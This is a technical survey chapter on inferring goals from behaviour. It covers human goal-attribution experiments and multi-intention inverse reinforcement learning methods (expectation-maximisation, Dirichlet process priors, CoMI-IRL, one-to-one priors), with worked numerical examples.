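The changing-goal prior's lead over the heuristic is small, 0.97 against 0.96, and depends mostly on this one group of animations. Its best-fitting γ of 0.25, taken literally, implies that the alien changes its goal about once every four to six steps, depending on whether a fresh draw can return the old goal. Baker and colleagues call 0.25 a low value, but few people would expect anyone to change goals that often on a walk of 13 steps. The parameter may partly reflect a tendency to give recent moves more weight, whatever people believe about changes of mind.

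In the second experiment, another 16 participants judged the alien's past goals in 95 animations. They watched each path up to its last stopping point, then saw a mark at an earlier point and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" there. The single-goal and subgoal priors both did badly because they allow only one answer for the whole path, whereas participants' answers varied along it.

This is the clearest evidence in the study that people don't always assume a fixed goal. However, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have made people readier to infer changes, and the best-fitting γ rose to 0.65. They had told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, and asking about one moment in a path suggests that the answer may differ at another. In their 2007 paper, which describes an earlier analysis with almost the same animations, they report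 that the ratings people gave looking back correlated at 0.89 with ratings from a different group who hadn't seen how the path ended. Knowing the ending seems to have changed people's answers only a little. The subgoal prior scored 0.78 in that analysis, against 0.58 in 2009, so its score depends on how the researchers set it up, but it still came well behind the changing-goal prior.

In the third experiment, 23 participants saw up to four complete paths by the same alien, from different starting points to the same visible goal. After each one, they predicted the alien's path from a new starting point by rating whether it was more likely to go directly to the goal or pass through a possible subgoal. The researchers varied whether the example paths were direct, whether there was a wall, and how far out of the way the subgoal was.

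Participants came to expect the indirect path when the earlier paths had made detours that the wall didn't explain. This expectation was stronger when the detours were longer and when more paths went through the same spot. When the alien had only gone round a wall, participants didn't infer a subgoal. Infants seem to make a similar distinction. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker and colleagues, describes a 2002 study by Gergely and colleagues in which an adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, most infants used their foreheads a week later. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only a few did, and the rest used their hands.

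The subgoal prior's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the adults' predictions, and it did well over a wide range of β and κ. The single-goal prior always predicts the direct path, and its correlation with people's ratings was about zero. The changing-goal prior failed because it treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal. It therefore predicted more arbitrary changes but gave little information about where they would lead.

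### Why no single prior won

The changing-goal prior performed best in the first two experiments, and the subgoal prior performed best in the third. One reason is that the tasks differed. An observer inferring what somebody wants now needs to react quickly when that person changes direction, and it makes little difference whether the person has changed their mind or finished an errand. The difference matters a great deal for predicting tomorrow's route, because the person may repeat an errand at the same place, while a change of mind gives no reason to expect another one there.

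The paths differed too. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen in an experiment, and then infer a particular goal of that kind. To check this, they calculated how probable each version made the full set of animations, without using people's ratings. In every experiment, the version that made the animations most probable also best matched those ratings. In the third, for instance, the log probability was −236.5 for subgoals and −294.3 for changing goals (closer to zero is better).

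This supports their suggestion, but the two measures agree only on the best models. In the first experiment, the latest-move heuristic explained the animations worst, with a score of −778.5, but matched people's judgements second best. A prior can therefore predict what observers will say about a path even if it explains the path itself poorly.

The aliens had no goals. The researchers made the paths in the first two experiments by choosing a destination and a route round or through the wall. The correlations therefore measure how well each prior describes what observers assume about actors, not how often actors really stick to a goal, change it or make stops. Suppose the person in the corridor wanted the library all along but had forgotten which end it was at. They walk six steps west, remember, and turn round. Most observers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the person had changed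 their mind, and the changing-goal prior would give the same wrong answer. All four versions assume that the agent knows its surroundings, so none can represent what actually happened.

The results are still useful for designing a learner. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't get from observation alone, and these experiments measure some of those assumptions, at least for dots in a maze. Researchers also test priors without human observers, by fitting models with switching goals directly to recorded behaviour.

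### Learning how many subgoals there are

In the maze experiments, the subgoal prior allowed at most one stop. Real tasks can have several, and the same task may need different stops on different days. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) presents a learner that infers both the stops and how many different sequences of stops there are.

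The setting is a warehouse with nine items in three rows. Each job has a destination and one or more item lists. A list names one to three items, at most one from each row, so there are 63 possible lists. For each delivery, the worker follows one of the job's lists. Workers may also pick up extra items, but only if doing so doesn't lengthen their route. Passing an item is therefore weak evidence that it was on the list, while going out of the way for it is strong evidence.

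The learner doesn't know how many lists a job has. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that sets no limit on the number of groups but favours reusing those it already has. With N paths in total, the prior probabilities for which list lies behind a given path are:

P(a list already in use) = n / (N − 1 + α)

P(a new list) = α / (N − 1 + α)

Here, n is the number of other paths that the learner currently assigns to that list, and α sets how readily it adds a new list. The learner multiplies these numbers by the probability of the path under each list, using Boltzmann rationality for the steps between stops. A path that misses an item on a list has zero probability under that list. The assignments depend on one another, so the learner starts with a separate list for every path and reassigns the paths one at a time, over thousands of rounds. It counts how often each list comes up.

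Nakahashi and colleagues set α to 0.015, so if seven paths share a list, the prior probability that the eighth needs a new one is only about 0.002. This prior is close to assuming one list per job, but unlike a strict single-goal prior, it still allows more lists if the evidence is strong enough.

To compare the learner with people, Nakahashi and colleagues recruited 29 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and then said how many item lists the job had and what was on them. The learner's probabilities correlated at 0.973 with the proportion of participants who chose each list. Part of this figure is probably easy to achieve, because most of the 63 lists are implausible for any given job. But three simpler methods had the same advantage and did much worse:

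| Method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet process over item lists | 0.973 |
| The same inference for each path separately | 0.644 |
| The longest list each path could have followed | 0.495 |
| The share of paths that pass all the items on a list | 0.267 |

The comparison with the second row is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in whether paths can share a list. In one job, every path detoured to collect item 5 and also passed other items. People and the full model concluded that the list contained only item 5, since the other items varied and a shared list explained all eight paths. The simpler methods inferred more lists than necessary. In another job, with one list for item 1 and another for item 3, every path was a shortest route to the destination, so no single path showed that the worker wanted anything on the way. People and the full model still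 found both lists, because the same items came up too often to be a coincidence.

A second experiment used the learner in a simulated assistant. A worker program picked a destination and one of its lists. The assistant watched the first part of the worker's route, guessed which item from the last row was on the list, and went to fetch it. The worker scored 100 points for a completed delivery and lost 2 for every move. After only a few example paths, an assistant with the full model earned the workers nearly as many points as one that knew the lists in advance. It generally did better than assistants that used the simpler methods, and its results varied less from one set of examples to another.

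Nakahashi and colleagues set the item lists in both experiments, so they could check the learner's inferences against the right answers as well as against people's judgements. But the simulated workers were programs that always took the best route for a list of the kind the learner was searching for. The simulation shows that the model can recover goals from a few examples when its assumptions about those goals are correct.

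## Sorting many demonstrations into groups with one goal each

The learner in the warehouse study had to work out which deliveries followed the same item list and what was on each list. Similarly, many IRL methods work out which demonstrations share a reward function and what each reward function is. They assume that each demonstration comes from exactly one of K goals, and that several demonstrations may share a goal. This prior allows a person to want coffee on Monday and a book on Tuesday, but not to switch from one goal to the other during a single walk.

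If K, the number of groups, is 1, everyone has the same goal. If K equals the number of demonstrations, each one can have its own goal, but the learner may have only a few steps to infer it from. Values in between let the learner combine evidence from demonstrations that share a goal, provided it can work out which ones do.

### One reward for everybody

Suppose the way to the café leads past five puddles. At each one, a person can walk through or go round, and going round takes two extra steps. Each step costs 1 and each puddle walked through costs c, so c is the number of extra steps the person would accept to stay dry. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives:

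P(go round) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − c))

Ada makes the trip twice, going round five puddles the first time and four the second. Ben also makes it twice, going round two puddles and then one. The best-fitting penalty c makes the probability of going round a puddle equal to the observed share. Ada's share is 9 out of 10, which gives a penalty of 4.2 steps. Ben's is 3 out of 10, which gives 1.2.

The four walks include 12 detours at 20 puddles. A learner that fits one reward function to all four infers a puddle penalty of 2.4, which is wrong for both Ada and Ben. A robot using this penalty would lead Ada through a puddle when going round takes three extra steps, although she would rather go round. It would also lead Ben round a puddle when that takes two extra steps, although he would rather walk through. More walks in the same proportions would only increase the learner's confidence in 2.4.

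If the walks had names on them, the learner could fit Ada's and Ben's separately. Often it has only the recordings.

### Expectation-maximisation

In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011), Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues infer the groups and the reward functions together using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the label identifying the goal behind each demonstration.

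The learner starts by guessing the K reward functions and the share of demonstrations that belongs to each goal, ρ₁ to ρ_K. It then alternates between two steps.

1. **Assign.** For each demonstration i and goal j, calculate the probability z that this goal produced this demonstration:

   z_ij = ρ_j · P(demonstration i | goal j) / Σ_l ρ_l · P(demonstration i | goal l)

2. **Update.** Set each ρ_j to the average of z_ij over all demonstrations. Then fit each reward function again, counting demonstration i with weight z_ij:

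   new reward for goal j = the one that maximises Σ_i z_ij · log P(demonstration i | goal j)

The assignment step uses Bayes' theorem. The update step is ordinary single-goal IRL on weighted data, so almost any IRL algorithm can do it. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used gradient ascent, which adjusts the reward in small steps that make the behaviour more probable.

The four walks are sorted with K = 2, starting with penalties of 3 and 1 and equal shares. A person goes round a puddle with probability 0.73 under the first goal and 0.27 under the second. Ben's first walk has two detours and three wet crossings, so its probability is 0.73² × 0.27³, or about 0.010, under the first goal and 0.27² × 0.73³, or about 0.028, under the second. The weight on the first goal is therefore 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.028), or about 0.27.

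The other three weights are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.05. The four weights average 0.57, which becomes the first goal's new share. To update that goal's penalty, the learner adds up the weighted detours (0.99 × 5 + 0.95 × 4 + 0.27 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.4) and divides by the weighted number of puddles, 11.3. The result, 0.83, corresponds to a penalty of 3.6. The same calculation for the second goal gives 1.2.

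| Walk | Puddles avoided | Weight on goal 1, round 1 | Round 2 | When the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, first | 5 of 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ada, second | 4 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Ben, first | 2 of 5 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Ben, second | 1 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| *Penalties after the update* | | *3.6 and 1.2* | *3.9 and 1.2* | *4.2 and 1.3* |

The final penalties are close to those the learner would have found if the walks had been labelled with names, but this depends on the starting penalties. If both start at 2.4, the two goals explain every walk equally well, so the weights never differ between walks and the learner stays at the pooled average. EM never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but it can stop at a poor solution that small changes don't improve.

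Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles. They generated 12 paths, five from an expert that avoided the puddles and seven from one that ignored them. They set K to 5, and the method returned two distinct policies and three copies. It assigned the unambiguous paths to the right expert. One path from the expert that ignored puddles could have come from either expert, and the method gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other one.

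In a driving simulator, one person imitated four kinds of driver, who differed in whether they avoided other cars or hit them and whether they minded leaving the road. The learner then received a new drive in one of these styles. Using the groups worked much better than learning from the new drive alone or from all the drives pooled. This supports the argument against pooling, although the four styles were extreme and the new drive was always in the same style.

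### What a weight of 0.27 means

The weight of 0.27 on Ben's first walk doesn't mean that he was 27 per cent a puddle-avoider. The model says that one goal produced the whole walk, and the weight expresses doubt about which. The difference shows in how the probabilities combine:

One goal for the whole walk: P(walk) = Σ_j ρ_j · Π_t P(action t | goal j)

A fresh goal at every puddle: P(walk) = Π_t Σ_j ρ_j · P(action t | goal j)

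In the first formula, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the actions in a walk before summing over goals, so every action has to fit the same goal. If people do keep one goal for a whole walk, more puddles will usually push the weight towards 0 or 1.

The weight can also approach 0 or 1 when the assumption of one goal per demonstration is false. Suppose somebody walks around the first five of ten puddles and then, after rain has ruined their shoes, walks through the rest. With the settled values above, the learner gives a probability of 0.99 that this person never much minded puddles. The first half of the walk fits the other goal better, but the learner assumes one goal for the whole walk, and five wet crossings are stronger evidence than five detours. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet drop this restriction in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* and let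 the reward function change within a demonstration.

The weights also help a robot decide what to do for someone new. In Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method, the robot averages the reward functions, weighting each by how probable its goal is for this person. Before the newcomer reaches a puddle, the averaged penalty is 2.7, close to the pooled estimate. It rises to 3.4 after the newcomer goes round one puddle and to 4.0 after three. The pooled learner can't adapt to the newcomer in this way because it has no groups to weight.

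### Letting the data choose the number of goals

EM requires choosing the number of goals, K, in advance, and fit alone is a poor basis for that choice. Adding a goal never makes the best possible fit worse, and with one goal per walk, the learner would again have to infer each goal from five puddles. Two goals make the four walks about four times as probable as one goal does, but this is weak evidence for a second goal because the two-goal model has three adjustable numbers and the one-goal model has one.

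Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process prior for the groups, the same prior that Nakahashi and colleagues later used for item lists. After the learner has sorted M demonstrations, the next one starts a new group with prior probability α / (M + α). With α = 1, this probability is 0.2 for the fifth walk and about 0.01 for the hundred-and-first, so the number of groups grows slowly with the data. The expected number under this prior is about two for four walks, five for a hundred and seven or eight for a thousand. The modeller doesn't have to choose the number of groups, K, but still has to choose α.

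Choi and Kim's algorithm takes one demonstration at a time, removes it from its group and proposes a group drawn from the prior. If that group is new, the algorithm also draws a reward function for it at random. It always accepts a move that makes the demonstration more probable, and accepts any other move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one. Ben's first walk, for instance, is about 40 times as probable under a penalty of 1.3 as under 4.2, so the algorithm always accepts a move to the low-penalty group and accepts the reverse move about one time in 40. After going through all the demonstrations, the algorithm adjusts each group's reward function and starts again. The record of many rounds approximates the posterior over groupings, including the number of groups.

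Choi and Kim compared this method with EM in a simulated highway task with three kinds of driver. The loss in the table is how much reward a driver would lose, under their own reward function, by following the policy the learner recommends instead of their best policy.

| Method | Average loss | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Each demonstration on its own | 0.52 | none |
| EM with K = 3, the true number | 4.53 | 2.2 |
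| EM with K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when it had the correct K. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it must often have merged two kinds of driver and fitted one reward function to both. With six groups available, it usually found about three and left the rest unused. A K above the true number of groups gives EM more chances to start near each real goal, which may also be why K = 5 worked for the two experts on the puddle grid. A learner that merged the wrong drivers did almost nine times as badly as one that made no groups (top row).

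Grouping also helps only when there is enough data. In a gridworld with three reward functions, neither EM nor the Dirichlet process did much better than separate inference with only a few demonstrations per agent. Both improved with more demonstrations, and the Dirichlet process outperformed EM whether Choi and Kim set EM's number of groups to the true number or to two or three times that.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' EM method assumes that a new demonstration comes from one of the goals already found. Choi and Kim's Dirichlet process instead gives a probability of α / (M + α) to a new goal, so it can infer a separate goal for a person who jumps into every puddle, rather than assuming they share Ben's goal and pursue it carelessly.

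### Grouping by behaviour before inferring goals

EM and the Dirichlet process both group demonstrations that the same reward function explains. Poor reward functions therefore lead to poor groups, which lead to poor reward functions, and it can be hard to tell which went wrong first. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) introduces CoMI-IRL, which groups demonstrations by their observed behavior before inferring a reward function for each group.

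The method has three stages. First, a neural network turns each demonstration into a point on a sphere. During training, the network makes two slightly different versions of each demonstration by randomly switching off some of its units. It learns to place the two versions close together, to keep different demonstrations apart, and to place short segments near the demonstration they came from. The method then links each point to its nearest neighbours. If the resulting graph falls into separate pieces, each piece is a group. If it doesn't, an algorithm looks for densely linked regions and chooses a division that barely changes when the algorithm's settings change. In the last stage, an ordinary single-goal method learns a reward function for each group.

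The main comparison is with Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 method that trains a neural network to imitate the demonstrations. The network's behaviour depends on a code, and each of the code's K possible values represents a group and its reward. Ess-InfoGAIL must be given K and labels for a small sample of the demonstrations, about 1 per cent in this comparison.

Mone and colleagues used five simulated robots. Reacher and Pusher are arms with six possible targets. Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah can move forwards, move backwards or stay balanced. They trained one expert policy per goal, recorded 100 demonstrations from each, and ran Ess-InfoGAIL with K set to 3, 6 and 12. To make K too small for the arms, they removed the labels for three of the six targets but kept the demonstrations. To make it too large, they duplicated labels.

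The scores below are normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the groups match the true goals exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. The last column gives the scores for k-means, a simple clustering method that Mone and colleagues applied directly to the recordings with the true K.

| Robot (true number of goals) | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 12 | CoMI-IRL | K-means, true K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
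| Reacher (6) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Pusher (6) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker2D (3) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Ess-InfoGAIL scored best at the true K on every robot. On Hopper, doubling K lowered the score from perfect to 0.58. If K is too small, demonstrations of the missing goals end up in the remaining groups, and if it is too large, the method splits real groups to fill the extra codes. In Pusher and Hopper, its learned policies also earned good rewards only at the true K.

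The last column gives a baseline for judging CoMI-IRL's lead. On Pusher and Hopper, the goals look so different that k-means separates them perfectly, as long as it knows K. The neural network helps most on Reacher and Walker2D, where the recordings overlap. On Walker2D, CoMI-IRL's policies earned significantly more reward than Ess-InfoGAIL's with one of the two reward-learning algorithms that Mone and colleagues tried, but not with the other.

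They also tried a version of the Dirichlet process approach on the same robots. With planning, each round would have taken about 50 hours. A faster version without planning scored 0.00 on four of the five robots and 0.07 on Walker2D. That version could hardly represent what the robots were doing, so these scores don't show that the prior is wrong for such tasks. But for now, researchers who work with continuous movements have few practical ways to use it.

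CoMI-IRL has so far sorted only the behaviour of trained programs with a handful of distinct goals. Mone and colleagues say that real-world data may have subtler differences. Even in the easy cases, when they held back one of the three goals and added it later, the method divided the Hopper and HalfCheetah demonstrations into too many groups.

### One goal pursued in two styles

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups instead of six because it made a separate group for each combination of target and elbow position. The robot arm has two joints and can reach most points with its elbow bent either way, and the expert policies used both positions.

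Mone and colleagues count this as a success. The groups match a real difference in the data, and a user can choose which way the elbow bends, which Ess-InfoGAIL doesn't allow. But the expert's reward depended only on how close the fingertip was to the target, so the learner found twelve goals where there were six. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions are equivalent, CoMI-IRL's individual rewards were on average 0.71 from the true one, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with K = 6. Each group's reward penalized the other elbow position. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, but that requires knowing which two groups share a target.

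People also do one job in several ways. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes workers who sort onions on a conveyor. Sometimes they pick up a few and inspect them closely, and sometimes they roll the onions to see more of their surface, which is faster but less accurate. The paper treats each technique as a separate reward function. A manager who wants to know what the workers are trying to achieve might say they have one goal, to remove bad onions, but trade speed against accuracy differently at different times. A robot working beside them, though, needs to know which technique to expect.

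Grouping by behaviour also works poorly when people with the same goal start in different places. If the café is in the middle of the corridor, one person might walk to it from the east end and another from the west end. Their states and actions have almost nothing in common, so a method that compares these directly would tend to separate them, even though the reward "−1 per step until the café" explains both walks. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) combines the approaches. It first clusters demonstrations by features, the quantities on which the reward may depend, and uses these clusters only as a starting point for EM, which can then move a demonstration if another reward function explains it better.

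### Two goals that look the same

No method can separate two goals that always lead to the same behaviour, such as getting coffee and getting a newspaper from the kiosk next to the café. Their likelihoods are equal, so they cancel in the assignment step and the weights stay at ρ whatever the data. EM will return one goal or two copies of it, and a Dirichlet process will usually produce a single group because its prior favours fewer groups. Grouping demonstrations by appearance also merges the two goals. The number of groups is therefore at best the number of goals that can be distinguished from behaviour.

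Partial overlap is more common. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives the example of a driver with three possible destinations along one road. The driver does the same thing up to the first exit, whatever the destination. This stretch is harmless for EM because it supports all three goals equally and the later turns distinguish between them.

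This overlap causes more trouble for InfoGAIL, a forerunner of Ess-InfoGAIL, which rewards the imitator partly for making its code recognisable from its behaviour. The code can't be recognisable on the shared stretch, so an imitator that drives exactly like the expert gets less reward there than after the exit. Bighashdel and colleagues developed a form of EM for settings where the learner doesn't know the rules of the environment. Their method did better than InfoGAIL in experiments with simulated robots and a synthetic driver, especially as the overlap increased.

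### Preferences that vary by degree

Ada and Ben fall neatly into two groups because there are only two of them. Among a thousand people, the dislike of puddles might take any value from 0 to 6. A mixture model will still divide them into groups, but the boundaries will be largely arbitrary.

This can make a learner's estimate worse as it observes more of a person's behavior. Suppose it has found two equally common goals, with penalties of 1.5 and 4.5, and is then given a new person whose true penalty is 3. Before it observes any of the person's choices, its estimate is the weighted average of the two penalties, which is exactly 3. The person then goes around 37 of the next 50 puddles, about as many as expected with a penalty of 3. This is more probable under 4.5 than under 1.5, so the weight on the higher penalty rises above 0.99 and the estimate moves to about 4.5. A Dirichlet process could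 add a third group at 3, but it would keep adding groups between the existing ones as the data grew.

The structured priors of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, which give related tasks separate reward functions from a shared distribution, fit this case better. With a single number such as the puddle penalty, and a normal distribution for the population, the effect is roughly:

estimate = w · (person's own best fit) + (1 − w) · (population average), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

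Here, τ² is the variance of the penalty between people and s² is the uncertainty in one person's fit. Suppose the population average is 2.4 and τ is 1. Somebody who goes round four puddles out of five has a best fit of 3.4, but s² is 1.25, so w is only 0.44 and the estimate is 2.8. If they go round 40 out of 50, the best fit is the same, but w is 0.89 and the estimate is 3.3. Without group boundaries, a person can't be assigned to the wrong group, and the estimate moves towards their own value as evidence accumulates.

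Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf work with whole reward functions and propose two models. One uses the Boltzmann formula, with a separate reward function and β for each demonstration. They call this choice of formula awkward and hard to justify, so the other model avoids it. It estimates the person's policy from the recorded actions, then calculates how far that policy falls short of the best possible one under each candidate reward function. It applies a prior over the size of this shortfall. A modeller may find it easier to say that people usually come within some margin of the best outcome than to specify a formula for their errors.

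The experiments used small simulated problems. One kept the number of demonstrations at ten and divided them among one, two, five or ten tasks. The structured prior's advantage over imitating the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. Another experiment used randomly generated environments, with one 50-step demonstration per task. The structured prior improved as more tasks arrived, because the learner could better estimate the distribution the tasks came from. A model that assumed one reward function for all the demonstrations slowly got worse.

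These tests favoured the structured prior because the researchers drew the tasks from the kind of distribution that the learner assumed. If a population consists of two sharply different groups, a prior with a single peak will pull the estimates for Ada and Ben towards a middle value that fits nobody. The pull is stronger when the learner has seen less of each person, so with only a few puddles apiece, both estimates move back towards 2.4.

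## Assuming that each goal belongs to only one agent or behaviour

Methods that group demonstrations assume that some demonstrations share a goal. A learner can instead use the one-to-one prior, which assumes that no two agents or behaviours have the same goal.

The one-to-one prior is easiest to define with a table that has a row for each agent and a column for each possible goal. A cell contains 1 if the agent has that goal and 0 otherwise. If every agent has exactly one goal, each row adds up to 1. The prior also requires each column to add up to at most 1. If the learner watches one person on several occasions, the rows are behaviours instead of agents, and the same rule applies.

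Assuming that no two agents share a goal excludes most of the possible ways to assign goals to agents. Five possible goals can be assigned to five agents in 3,125 ways (5⁵) if agents may share goals, but in only 120 (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) if they may not. Under this assumption, a learner that has worked out four of the agents' goals can infer the fifth without watching that agent. But if three people enter a corridor with only two destinations, no assignment satisfies the assumption, and Bayes' theorem gives no answer.

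A weaker assumption, easily confused with this one, is that goals are specific to a person. Under the weaker assumption, Ada's goal is no evidence about Ben's, and the columns can add up to anything.

### Two people and two destinations

Suppose Ada's first movements have a probability of 0.8 if she wants the café and 0.2 if she wants the library. For Ben's first movements, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Each person is equally likely beforehand to want either place. There are four possible arrangements of goals, and the learner measures how well each fits their movements by multiplying Ada's probability by Ben's.

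| Ada wants | Ben wants | Fit | Posterior, independent goals | Posterior, no shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Café | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Café | Library | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Library | Café | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Library | Library | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If the goals are independent, the probability that Ben wants the café is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. If Ada and Ben can't share a goal, it is 0.12 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.27. Ben's own movements favour the café, but Ada's favour it more strongly, so the learner infers that Ben is probably going to the library. If he is, the prior has helped the learner identify his goal before his own movements were enough to do so.

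The rule also makes inference harder when there are many agents, because the learner can't deal with each agent separately, as it could if their goals were independent. Finding the single most probable arrangement is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. But to calculate the probability of one agent's goal, the learner has to add up the probabilities of all the permitted arrangements, and nobody knows a fast exact method for doing this in general.

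### When both people want coffee

If the prior rules out shared goals entirely, the odds that Ben wants the café are the odds from his own movements divided by the odds from Ada's. Here that is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, which again gives a probability of 0.27. If both people want coffee and keep walking west, with β = 1, both odds grow by the same factor, so the probability for Ben stays at 0.27 however far they go.

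A small mistake by one of them makes the result worse. If Ada takes ten steps west while Ben takes nine west and one east, the learner's probability that Ben wants the café falls to 0.007, even though his own movements alone would put the odds in favour of the café at more than ten million to one. More data can therefore make the learner nearly certain of a wrong answer. Which person it gets wrong depends on who happens to make more mistakes.

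A soft penalty avoids this problem. One way to write it is:

P(arrangement) ∝ λ^(number of pairs who share a goal) × the product of the individual priors

At λ = 0 this is the strict ban, and at λ = 1 the goals are independent. Values between 0 and 1 make sharing less likely without ruling it out, and values above 1 make it more likely. The next table shows the probability that Ben wants the café as both people keep walking west.

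| Assumption | At first | 1 more step each | 2 more | 3 more | 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent goals (λ = 1) | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| Mild penalty (λ = 0.1) | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| Strong penalty (λ = 0.01) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.997 |
| Strict ban (λ = 0) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With λ = 0.01, the learner starts by assigning a 1 per cent chance to the two sharing a goal. Its first answer is almost the same as under the ban, but after each takes two more steps, the café becomes the more probable goal for Ben. A strong penalty therefore provides nearly all the early benefit of a ban when people have different goals, and delays the right answer by only a few steps when they share one.

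### A similar assumption in word learning

Psychologists have studied a similar assumption in children learning words. Their findings apply to goals only by analogy, where words stand for agents and the things they name stand for goals.

*Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (Gandhi and Lake, 2019) describes a 1988 experiment by Markman and Wachtel. A child who knows the word "cup" sees a cup and an unfamiliar object, and the experimenter asks for "the dax". Children tend to pick the unfamiliar object, as if a thing that already has a name doesn't need another. This mutual exclusivity bias works like a soft penalty, because with enough evidence children still learn that a Dalmatian is also a dog.

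Gandhi and Lake tested whether neural networks acquire this bias. They made up 100 words and 100 objects, matched them one to one, and trained networks on 90 of the pairs. They then gave each network the ten remaining words and added up the probability it assigned to the ten remaining objects. A network that had learned the one-to-one pattern would score 1, and one that spread its probability evenly over all 100 objects would score 0.1.

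None of the more than 400 networks Gandhi and Lake tried came close to 1. Nearly all put most or all of their probability on objects that already had names, the reverse of what children do. This happens because any probability given to an object that is never the right answer is taken from the objects that are, so training pushes it towards zero. These were plain networks from 2019, and Gandhi and Lake mention other work in which a network learned to make the inference after explicit training on it.

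They also asked whether the bias would suit real data. In English-to-German translation, a sentence with a new English word also contained a new German word more than 90 per cent of the time for roughly the first 4,000 sentences, but less often as more of the vocabulary became familiar. In image recognition, they showed a network some kinds of object much more often than others. After about 9,000 images, the network gave unseen kinds less than a 5 per cent chance, although they kept appearing more often than that until about 111,000 images. The bias is therefore most useful early on, when much is still unnamed, and a fixed penalty would be too weak at first or too strong later.

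Nematzadeh, Shekarchi and colleagues (2020), in *Competition in Cross-situational Word Learning*, put the bias into formulas. Their learner receives a set of words and a set of referents (the things the words might name) and has to work out which belong together over many such scenes. It stores an association strength θ(w, r) for each word w and referent r. Competition can run in either direction:

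Words compete for a referent: a(w | r) = θ(w, r) / Σ θ(w′, r), summed over the words w′ in the utterance

Referents compete for a word: a(r | w) = θ(w, r) / Σ θ(w, r′), summed over the referents r′ in the scene

Suppose a child hears "cup" and "dax" while looking at a cup and a gadget. The association between "cup" and the cup is 9, and the other three word-object associations are each 1. When words compete for objects, "dax" gets 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 of the cup but 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 of the gadget. The learner adds these shares to its running totals, so the association between "dax" and the gadget grows five times as fast as the one between "dax" and the cup.

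The competition in both formulas is local, since it involves only the words or referents present at that moment. Nematzadeh and colleagues also tried global competition, in which a word's associations with every referent the learner has ever met must add up to 1. They trained six combinations on 6,000 utterances that adults had spoken to children, with scenes generated from the words. The best two both let words compete for referents locally. On words that had come up fewer than five times, these two scored 0.93 without global competition and 0.89 with it, where 1 is a perfect match to the correct meaning. The other four scored at least 0.24 lower.

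The tests most relevant to goals are those in which one-to-one matching is wrong. Two agents who share a goal are like two words for one thing, and an agent with two goals is like a word with two meanings. Both of the best learners could attach a second word to a familiar referent, because words compete only when they occur in the same utterance. But global competition among referents stopped a word from keeping two meanings, and its old meaning faded as the new one grew stronger. A similar goal learner might treat Ada and Ben as competing for the café only when they are in the corridor together, so Ada getting coffee on Monday wouldn't make it less likely to infer that Ben wants coffee on Tuesday.

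The analogy is limited because a language can do without a second name for a cup, which would be mostly redundant, whereas two people who both want lunch gain nothing by wanting different things. Infants also seem to treat names and preferences differently. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2012 study by Henderson and Woodward in which nine-month-olds generalised the names of objects from one person to another, but not preferences for objects.

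### Whose preference is it?

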